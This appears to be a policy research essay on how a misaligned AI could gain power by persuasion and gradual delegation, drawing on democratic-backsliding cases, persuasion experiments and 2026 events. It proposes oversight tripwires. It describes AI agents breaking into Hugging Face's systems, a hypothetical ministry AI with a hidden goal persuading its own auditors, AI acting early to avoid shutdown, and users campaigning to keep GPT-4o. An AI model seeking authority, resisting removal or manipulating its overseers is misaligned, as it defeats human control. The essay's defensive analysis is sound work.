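|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
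| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

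In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

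The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, with little at stake. A friend or a family doctor might persuade them better than a debating champion, and people might be more persuasive face to face.

The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) notes that most studies do this, and that much less research examines whether models try to persuade people unprompted. An AI that persuades well on request may not tend to persuade for its own purposes.

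### From a changed opinion to power

A person who changes their mind about a UK policy gives the AI no money, permissions or office. To get those, it would usually have to persuade particular people, often several.

Suppose five officials must all approve an extension of the AI's authority, and each has an independent 30% chance of doing so. If a conversation with the AI raises that to 43%, the chance that all five approve rises from 0.2% to 1.5%. If one official decides alone, the chance of approval rises from 30% to 43%. These numbers are only illustrative, because a 13-point change in agreement is not the same as a 13-point change in the probability of saying yes. The example fits what Bengio and colleagues warn, that persuasion is most dangerous where power is concentrated, because an AI then needs to influence only the leaders. It also suggests that requiring several approvals helps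 a great deal, unless all the officials take advice from the same AI.

The fading effects of persuasion are reassuring if an AI needs lasting public support, but less so if it needs only one decision. An official who signs a ten-year contract after a persuasive conversation can't cancel it just because she has changed her mind by the autumn. Nobody has yet measured what happens when people talk to a persuasive AI every day for years, as they do in the ministry.

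It also isn't obvious how much influence counts as power. Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: by actively exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, or by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports his argument that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The paper adds that if power just means being able to achieve a range of goals, an AI might seek it to benefit humanity. The ministry's AI has a hidden goal by assumption, but in a real case, growing influence alone would not prove that an AI had one.

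### Which mechanisms carry over

Researchers have no completed case of an AI gaining power by persuasion, so the comparison with elected leaders is an inference from political cases and from how people build and use AI systems.

It should be even harder to say when an AI has crossed a line than when a leader has. Constitutions often limit how long a president may serve, but few organisations set equally clear limits on what an AI may decide, and relying on an AI is often sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, stresses that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself, but becomes one when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. Outsiders can rarely see whether this has happened. In the ten-group example, fewer than four of the groups might see a violation. An openly hostile act, such as breaking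 into another organisation's computers, would be much easier to recognise.

An AI can gain power legally more easily than an elected leader can, but the law protects that power less. Orbán had to pass new laws, while a minister can usually take advice from any source and a company can hand routine decisions to software without asking anyone. But whoever delegates the authority can normally take it back without amending a constitution. Orbán's appointees had terms that outlasted his government. An AI has no such right to stay in its position, although long contracts or regulations requiring its use could make it similarly hard to remove.

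Partisan tolerance of violations should be weaker for an AI than for an elected leader, at least at first, because an AI has no party. Like Graham and Svolik's voters, people might overlook a violation to keep something they want, such as a useful service or an AI they are attached to, but they could often get much the same service from a competitor. This would change if politicians took sides. Jedlička writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people already politicise AI, and that rival interpretations of it can turn into coalitions and policy demands. If one party championed the ministry's system, its supporters might dismiss evidence against it as an attack on the party.

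Elites may be easier for an AI to win over. Montesinos had to pay heavily for cooperation, and the people he bribed knew they were doing wrong. An AI can give ministers and executives something valuable at almost no cost, and they need not feel corrupt for accepting it. Like Papen with Hitler in 1933, they may believe they can control it, and with better reason, since they can switch it off. The AI's main risk is exposure. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people are hard to persuade, so approaching them could reveal part of the plan. Operators often keep records of an AI's conversations, and a record of deliberate manipulation could do as much damage as Montesinos's tapes did.

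Backfire would probably come late, because it requires an act that people see as unjust, and good advice has no obvious victim. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, make gaining power gradually look too easy, because they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against AI, and some to show *reactance*, which is resistance to a perceived restriction of their freedom.

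He is probably right that there would be opposition. Hungary had plenty, and voters eventually removed Orbán, but that took 16 years. People who campaign against AI in general might also pay no attention to a helpful AI adviser in an energy ministry. Distrust of AI may not protect people from its arguments either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If people did uncover manipulation, however, they could react more strongly than they would against a politician, because an AI would have fewer loyal supporters to excuse it.

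Measurement is also likely to come late. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers have no external reference point for many of the systems they would want to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of human control in military uses might go undetected until people have already ceded authority.

This mechanism should be the easiest to weaken, though. V-Dem needs experts to judge whether a court is independent, but a ministry could count every day how many contracts its AI approved and how often officials overruled it. These counts measure formal authority better than influence, because officials who accept 98% of the AI's recommendations may be deferring blindly, or the recommendations may be good.

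### Why an AI could be easier to stop

An AI has no electoral mandate, so removing it would not overrule the voters. It also depends on hardware, electricity and the people who run it. Bengio and colleagues expect even a very capable rogue AI to rely on human infrastructure until robots become as dexterous and common as people. An AI that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to switch off, but it would need hacking skills as well as persuasive ones.

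An AI's developers can also modify it or study a copy. They could make it believe that they were about to replace it and watch whether it tried to escape, whereas Turkey's generals could only ask Erdoğan about his intentions. Bengio and colleagues mention such tests but urge extreme care, and an AI that hides its goals well could still pass.

Switching off an AI by mistake does less harm than a mistaken coup, because people can switch it on again. But the harm grows as they come to depend on it. Suppose a takeover by the ministry's AI would do 100 units of harm, and switching it off has a 90% chance of preventing that. If doing without the AI does 1 unit of harm, switching it off is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover is above about 1%. If the ministry depends on it so much that doing without it does 30 units of harm, the chance of a takeover must be above 33%. An AI can therefore become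 harder to remove just by being useful, without changing any rules.

The threat of removal also creates a risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI expecting its operators to shut it down or replace it might act early, even if its plan could fail. Leaders who are sure to lose office have a similar incentive in Luo and Przeworski's model.

### Why an AI could be harder to stop

An AI usually has no fixed term. Hungarians could vote on Orbán every four years, but the ministry's AI keeps its authority until somebody decides to review it.

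It can also speak to millions of people in private and could give each of them a different argument, whereas everyone in Hungary could see the government's billboards. Someone who suspects that an AI has manipulated them can't easily find out whether it has done the same to others, which would make it harder for people to coordinate. The company that runs the AI may be the only one able to see all the conversations, and it may be reluctant to look.

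Fidesz took three years to capture one court, but copies of one AI system could work in a ministry, its regulator and a newspaper at the same time. The copies would not necessarily work together, since they would have different instructions and information. If investigators found a hidden goal in one copy, they would have good reason to suspect the rest. The developer might then be able to correct them all at once, whereas Hungary had no comparable way to correct all of Orbán's appointees.

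The AI has a clearer advantage in speed. If the ministry's system approves 200 contracts a day and a committee reviews its work every three months, roughly 12,600 contracts go through between meetings, and the committee can look at only a sample. It can also tell the AI to approve fewer, but that would give up the speed the AI was adopted for.

An AI can advise the people who are supposed to check it, which may be the most worrying difference. Orbán had to replace judges or change their powers, but the ministry's AI writes the summaries its auditors read. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its own auditors, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI. The auditors could use a system from another developer, or check some of the records by hand, as long as they still employ people who know how.

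## How people have reacted to AI systems: break-ins, attachment and public office

Recent events suggest that people are not united in refusing on principle to let a machine govern them. Many were alarmed in 2026 when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, but thousands of users have campaigned to save an AI model, and Albania's prime minister has put an AI system in his cabinet. If people did share that principle, they could all object to the obvious fact that an AI adviser is not human, without having to agree on whether a particular contract went too far. This would give them the focal point that opponents of Orbán lacked.

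### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into parts of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was putting the agents through an internal security test and had meant to keep them off the internet, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

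On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. The Democrat Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" (all three are covered in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, Business Standard, 2026). Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.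 A day earlier, a legal advocacy group had asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

People in the industry were also worried. In July, employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories had to prove where they worked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access.

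Little of this has led to new law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. The most prominent agreement is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September (WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

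Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of them have promised more oversight, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. That answer combines two subjects, so some voters may have been thinking mainly of data centres near their homes.

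In June, the month before the break-in, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported that AI systems out-persuade human experts. That finding does not seem to have been followed by a similar series of pauses, bills and inquiries. A draft bill from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, also puts more emphasis on attacks and escapes than on persuasion. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would let the government stop a model only over an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developers' control. An AI that persuaded officials to give it authority might meet none of these conditions.

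But we can't infer from this contrast how people would react to AI persuasion outside an experiment. Hackenburg's participants had volunteered, while Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, which was already illegal. Not all of the official activity was a response to the break-in. Axios reported in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had begun its inquiry into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

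It is also unclear how much it mattered that the intruders weren't human. Hawley's proposed rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", would apply to any company, and both he and the group that sued directed their demands at OpenAI. If OpenAI's employees had broken into Hugging Face themselves, there would probably still have been a lawsuit and a hearing, but there would not have been a kill switch bill or a pause in training. People evidently had a fear particular to AI, that its makers might be unable to control it.

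### Users who campaigned for GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The protests resumed, but this time OpenAI went ahead, and the last business customers lost access in April.

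*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The users knew GPT-4o was an AI, and one wrote that "the Human-AI connection is not a bug".

Wu followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust in it or a relationship with it. But 29% appealed to users' rights, such as the right to choose a model, so part of the anger was about how OpenAI treated its customers. These shares are approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort the posts.

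The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and a petition reached 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. Some Chinese users wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*, 2026), and others planned street protests (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

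OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o for good by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had more of the warmth people had missed. But 0.1% is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share also understates how many people wanted to use the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

The way a company withdraws an AI may affect the reaction. In Lai's data, about 52% of posts that described the change as forced on users also argued in terms of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest, but the first group had only 31 posts. Lai suggests that companies could reduce the harm by offering archives or continued access to old models. Advance notice doesn't necessarily calm people. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, and Wu finds that posting peaked around the final retirement. The notice may have given users time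 to organise.

There were also safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reversed an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention the model. One member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". The warmth users wanted to keep may have been hard to separate from the flattery that worried the company. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement.

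Nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to recruit defenders. But if an ordinary product can gain them without trying, a misaligned AI whose goal was to stay in use could probably gain them too. OpenAI could ignore the protesters because few people depended on the model by then. A government might find it harder to ignore them if the AI also did work that nobody else could do.

### An AI minister in Albania

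In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Diella began as an assistant on a government website. A state agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

The virtual minister had less legal standing than its title suggested. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting it up and running it, so a person still answered for it. But the government gave no details of how people would supervise it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα: Διόρισε ρομπότ - υπουργό* (2025), a Greek news report.

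Rama presented the fact that Diella is not human as its main qualification. He told the New York Times that technology has no friends and doesn't accept coffee, while Albania is "a country of cousins" where fair dealing is difficult. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that critics, including some in parliament, called Diella unfit for office because it was not human. Opposition politicians said the appointment was unconstitutional. Despite these objections, Rama was still promoting Diella at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

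Other disputes were about the people behind Diella. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice it uses, sued the government for €1 million. She had agreed to their use for the website's assistant but not for a minister, and she said people in the street now called her Diella. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but agreed to hear the case. The agency that built Diella is under investigation over suspected bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the AI minister a smokescreen for embezzlement.

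Diella's appointment shows that a politician can give an AI the title of minister and keep it in the post for at least a year. But if Sula is right that Diella was mainly a front for human officials, Albanians had good reason to worry more about the officials than about the software, and their reaction doesn't show how they would treat an AI that held real power.

### AI advice and AI officials

Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make them resist it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten points on average. The label made no significant difference, even though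 more than nine in ten participants believed it. However, the policies were not very prominent, and the messages didn't ask anyone to give an AI power.

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some wrong ones, became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human. But Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

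Both can be true if people trust algorithms at first but forgive their mistakes less readily than other people's. An AI that made few visible mistakes would then benefit from not being human, at least until somebody caught it making a serious one.

People also disagree about whether an AI should hold office. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI. Across Europe 51% were in favour, and in Spain 66% were, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were against. The survey came before ChatGPT, and some respondents may only have been expressing irritation with their politicians. Even so, some people might not see an AI in office as a violation.

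### When being non-human would unite people

Everybody knows that an AI is not human, but they can't use that fact to decide when to resist, because it is as true when the AI drafts its first tender as when it starts to approve contracts. People who have accepted its help with one task have already decided that being non-human doesn't rule it out altogether.

The fact that an actor is an AI is more likely to unite people against it when it does something they would condemn anyone for, as at Hugging Face. They then have a clear violation to react to, fear losing control, and feel little loyalty to the intruder. That fact could also unite them if they had agreed beforehand that only a person may make certain decisions, such as ordering someone's detention. Handing such a decision to an AI would then be a visible breach that they could object to together.

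Human spokespeople could make even that event hard to see. If a minister signs whatever the AI recommends, a person still holds the office and formally makes the decision. Opponents would have to argue with the minister, and perhaps with many satisfied users, who could fairly say they were speaking for themselves.

A party that adopted the AI as its cause could make a united response even less likely. As in the polarised version of the ten-group example, opposition groups might then stay home no matter how alarmed they were, because they could not count on any of the party's supporters to join them.

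After the break-ins, Republicans and Democrats in the US both questioned OpenAI and sponsored the Kill Switch Act together, so the American response has not yet split neatly by party. But Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and if his supporters come to treat that as a party position, the response to the next incident may be more divided.

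## Setting thresholds for AI power that grows in small steps

During an incident, people who disagree about an AI will struggle to settle how much authority it should have had. They can make this easier by setting a *tripwire* beforehand, which is a measurable condition that triggers a stated response. AI developers already use something similar for capabilities such as hacking. The thresholds that OpenAI and Google have published are vaguer about persuasion, and they don't cover how much authority customers have given a system.

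### What a tripwire needs

A rule for the AI in the hypothetical energy ministry might let it approve no more than 30% of the ministry's contracts, by value, without human review. If it exceeds that share in any month, the national audit office publishes the figure within a week, and the AI gets no new permissions until a parliamentary committee has reviewed its role.

This rule has an observable quantity, a numerical threshold, a named decision-maker, a response fixed in advance, and publicity. Some of the earlier defences lacked one of these parts. Romania had no numerical threshold for covert campaigning, and the OAS has no fixed response to an unconstitutional alteration. Under the ministry's rule, the freeze is the default and lifting it takes a vote, whereas Hungary kept its EU vote unless the other governments agreed unanimously to act.

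Someone other than the minister should decide, because the minister benefits from the AI's work. Stix and colleagues recommend that two dedicated bodies, a team and a supervising board, oversee a company's internal use of AI systems. If the figure is public, legislators, auditors and journalists all know it, and each knows that the others do.

OpenAI has an alarm with most of these parts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that monitor the company's models during training and testing. If the detectors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But as OpenAI describes it, the alarm alerts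 only its own staff, so outsiders can't tell how often it goes off or whether the teams pause when it does.

### What to count

No single number captures how much power an AI has. These four are fairly easy to collect, but all of them can mislead.

| Quantity | How someone could evade it | How people could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions taken without human review | Officials approve everything without reading it | A high share may only mean that most of the decisions are trivial |
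| Permissions the system holds | The system asks an official with the right access to act for it | Permission to change other permissions matters more than fifty permissions to read files |
| Officials who rely on one system | The same model runs under several product names | Officials may rely on it because its advice is good |
| Time needed to revoke access | Staff rehearse the shutdown on a quiet day | A fast shutdown doesn't help if nobody can do the work afterwards |

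The easiest way to evade a threshold is probably to have officials approve the AI's recommendations without really checking them. An audit office could test for this by adding, say, 20 flawed recommendations to the ministry's queue over a year and withdrawing them before anyone signs a contract. If officials catch 17, the office can treat their review as real, but if they catch only three, it should count the decisions they "reviewed" as unreviewed.

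The time needed to revoke an AI's access includes both the time to switch it off and the time to replace the work it did. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a control system that lets OpenAI stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The energy ministry could perhaps switch off its AI just as fast and still need a year to hire people who can write a tender. The replacement time is a better measure of the AI's power, and the ministry can estimate it only by working without the AI for a while.

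Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and insufficient granularity among the reasons people don't notice they are losing control. A yearly survey of officials would lag, and a ministry-wide average could hide one department where the AI decides everything. The figures should also come from records that the AI can't edit or summarise, such as the contract register, because the ministry's auditors already rely on the AI for their summaries.

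### Why a limit must count small steps together

Suppose the ministry's AI approves 20% of contracts without review, and a rule requires a review of any single expansion of more than 5 percentage points. The ministry raises the share by 2 points every quarter. No increase is large enough to trigger a review, and after five years the AI approves 60% of contracts.

A limit of 10 points on total growth would take effect at the fifth step, after 15 months, when the share reaches 30%. But growth has to be measured from a fixed starting point. A limit of 10 points in any 12 months would never take effect, because four quarterly steps add up to only 8. If each review reset the count to zero, the AI could gain another 10 points before the next review. A cumulative limit therefore also needs an absolute ceiling.

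Google's rules for retesting its models handle part of this problem well. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a new version of a model with the last version that was fully assessed for dangerous capabilities, not just with the version before it, so several minor upgrades can together justify a new assessment. Each assessment resets the baseline, but Google's critical levels don't depend on that baseline, so a model that improves slowly can still reach them.

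### False alarms

Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of going off by mistake each month. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. An audit office that watched ten quantities, each with an alarm like this, would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and would get 2.4 a year on average.

Real problems may be much rarer than false alarms. Suppose a problem occurs in 10 months out of 2,000, and the alarm catches nine of them but also goes off by mistake in about 40 of the other 1,990 months. Only about 18% of alarms would then be real. Staff who have investigated about four false alarms for every real one have good reason to expect the next to be false, and may stop looking carefully.

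Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm the response would do. In the earlier shutdown example, a shutdown was justified only if the chance of a takeover was above about 1% at first, and above 33% once the ministry depended on the AI. An alarm that is right 18% of the time therefore justifies a shutdown early on but not later. Later, it could still justify freezing new permissions while people investigate, because a freeze does little harm.

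The audit office could also wait for alarms in two consecutive months before responding. That would cut the yearly chance of a false response to about 0.4%, but it would delay the response by a month. It would also miss more real problems. If the alarm has a 90% chance of catching a continuing problem each month, it would catch the problem in both of the first two months only 81% of the time. False alarms may also not be independent. A cold winter could raise the number of urgent energy contracts for several months in a row, and then the second alarm would add little information.

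Cautious safeguards already interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards on Astra, then its most capable model, would sometimes stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Do developers track persuasion?

In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included persuasion as one of four categories. The company removed it in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and limiting the use of its products for political campaigning.

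Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was "definitely not okay" with the removal of persuasion from the framework and said that other developers' frameworks should have included it too.

OpenAI covers harmful manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document sets out three numbered tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

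That position is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend heavily on who uses the model and how. It is a weaker reason to set no threshold, since Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure how much a model changes people's opinions. OpenAI could also set a threshold for what its monitoring finds after release.

Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports. A model reaches Google's level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google doesn't quantify "substantially" and describes the level as exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, runs studies with human participants to measure how effectively a model manipulates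 people and how often it attempts to. The second measure matters more for a misaligned AI, which might manipulate people without a user asking it to.

Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models at this level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That seems sensible for theft, but it would be too optimistic as a general argument, because the harm in Hungary developed so slowly that people had little to rally against for years.

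An AI that gains power by persuasion fits poorly into either company's scheme. Google's manipulation level covers people who misuse a model. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control cover abilities such as evading detection or acquiring resources against active countermeasures, but an AI may not need to evade anyone if officials willingly give it power. Google does have a separate level for models stealthy enough to undermine human control, which might catch such a model before release.

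But all these levels mainly describe a model's abilities, which do not change when a ministry lets the model approve contracts. The organisations that grant this authority therefore need their own thresholds.

### European law and the call for red lines

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

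The ministry's AI would probably escape the ban for most of its advice. Each recommendation is defensible and does little harm by itself. A prosecutor would have to show that the AI had used a forbidden technique, and choosing the more self-serving of two equally good options might not qualify. The ban should work better against an AI that tells officials outright lies.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the code, so European rules are probably part of the reason the company again lists manipulation as a risk. It has not yet published a numerical threshold for that risk.

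In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments. A red line forbids an act altogether, so it suits acts that nobody should do even once, which could include an AI changing its own permissions. Governments could hardly ban an AI from advising officials, so they would still need numerical limits on powers that are acceptable only in small amounts.

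### How thresholds erode

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause the development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

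This is a coordination problem again, and Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But competitors are usually close in this industry, so the exception could cover most of the situations where the promise would have mattered. Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the promise. A company that expects to abandon a threshold because of competition would do better to say at the start which rivals have to accept the same limit.

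Google's framework allows for this competitive pressure. When Google judges whether releasing a model is acceptable, it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, the weakest safeguards on the market can become everyone's standard.

Google can also move its *alert thresholds*, which warn that a model may be approaching a critical level. If a model sets one off but Google judges that the model is far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, Google may update the threshold as part of its response. Some adjustment is necessary, because a test that every new model sets off is useless. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a threshold was corrected or loosened to allow a release when the company that wants to release the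 model makes the decision. Companies can also revise their rules with little notice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the April 2026 version was the only one the company published without a press release.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed thresholds that all leading developers would observe. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its pause in September as one reason. It suggested tracking progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and making the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It gave no number, and said the limits could change as safeguards improve. Perplexity measures what a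 model has learned, so even a numerical threshold would not show how much authority people have given the model.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached its highest level

OpenAI's framework sets a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches it if it can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

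On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The next day it announced this and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face, after which it had paused some training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and on 3 September it released the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

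The release came two days after the designation, but OpenAI had by then been strengthening the safeguards for almost four weeks. Acting on "cannot rule out" was a good way to handle uncertainty, since proof might have come too late. The response was also expensive, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

The weaker part of the process was the decision to go ahead. OpenAI built the safeguards, tested them and judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, and OpenAI has other safeguards to back up the refusals. But without a required refusal rate, nobody outside the company could say whether 91.5% was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,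 a critique of the 2025 version, had argued that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so commit OpenAI to little.

So the threshold slowed OpenAI down and informed the public, but the company could still decide when to proceed. A similar rule for persuasion would be harder to apply. OpenAI's evaluators could show that Astra had broken into a browser, but there is no equally clear sign that a model has become too persuasive.

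### Objections to thresholds

A threshold can be useful even though the exact number is arbitrary. Nobody can prove that an AI may safely approve 30% of a ministry's contracts but not 31%. The usual limit of two presidential terms is also arbitrary, and it works partly because everyone can tell when a president has exceeded it. The number does have to be roughly right, because a limit that is far too low will produce constant alarms and one that is far too high will never matter.

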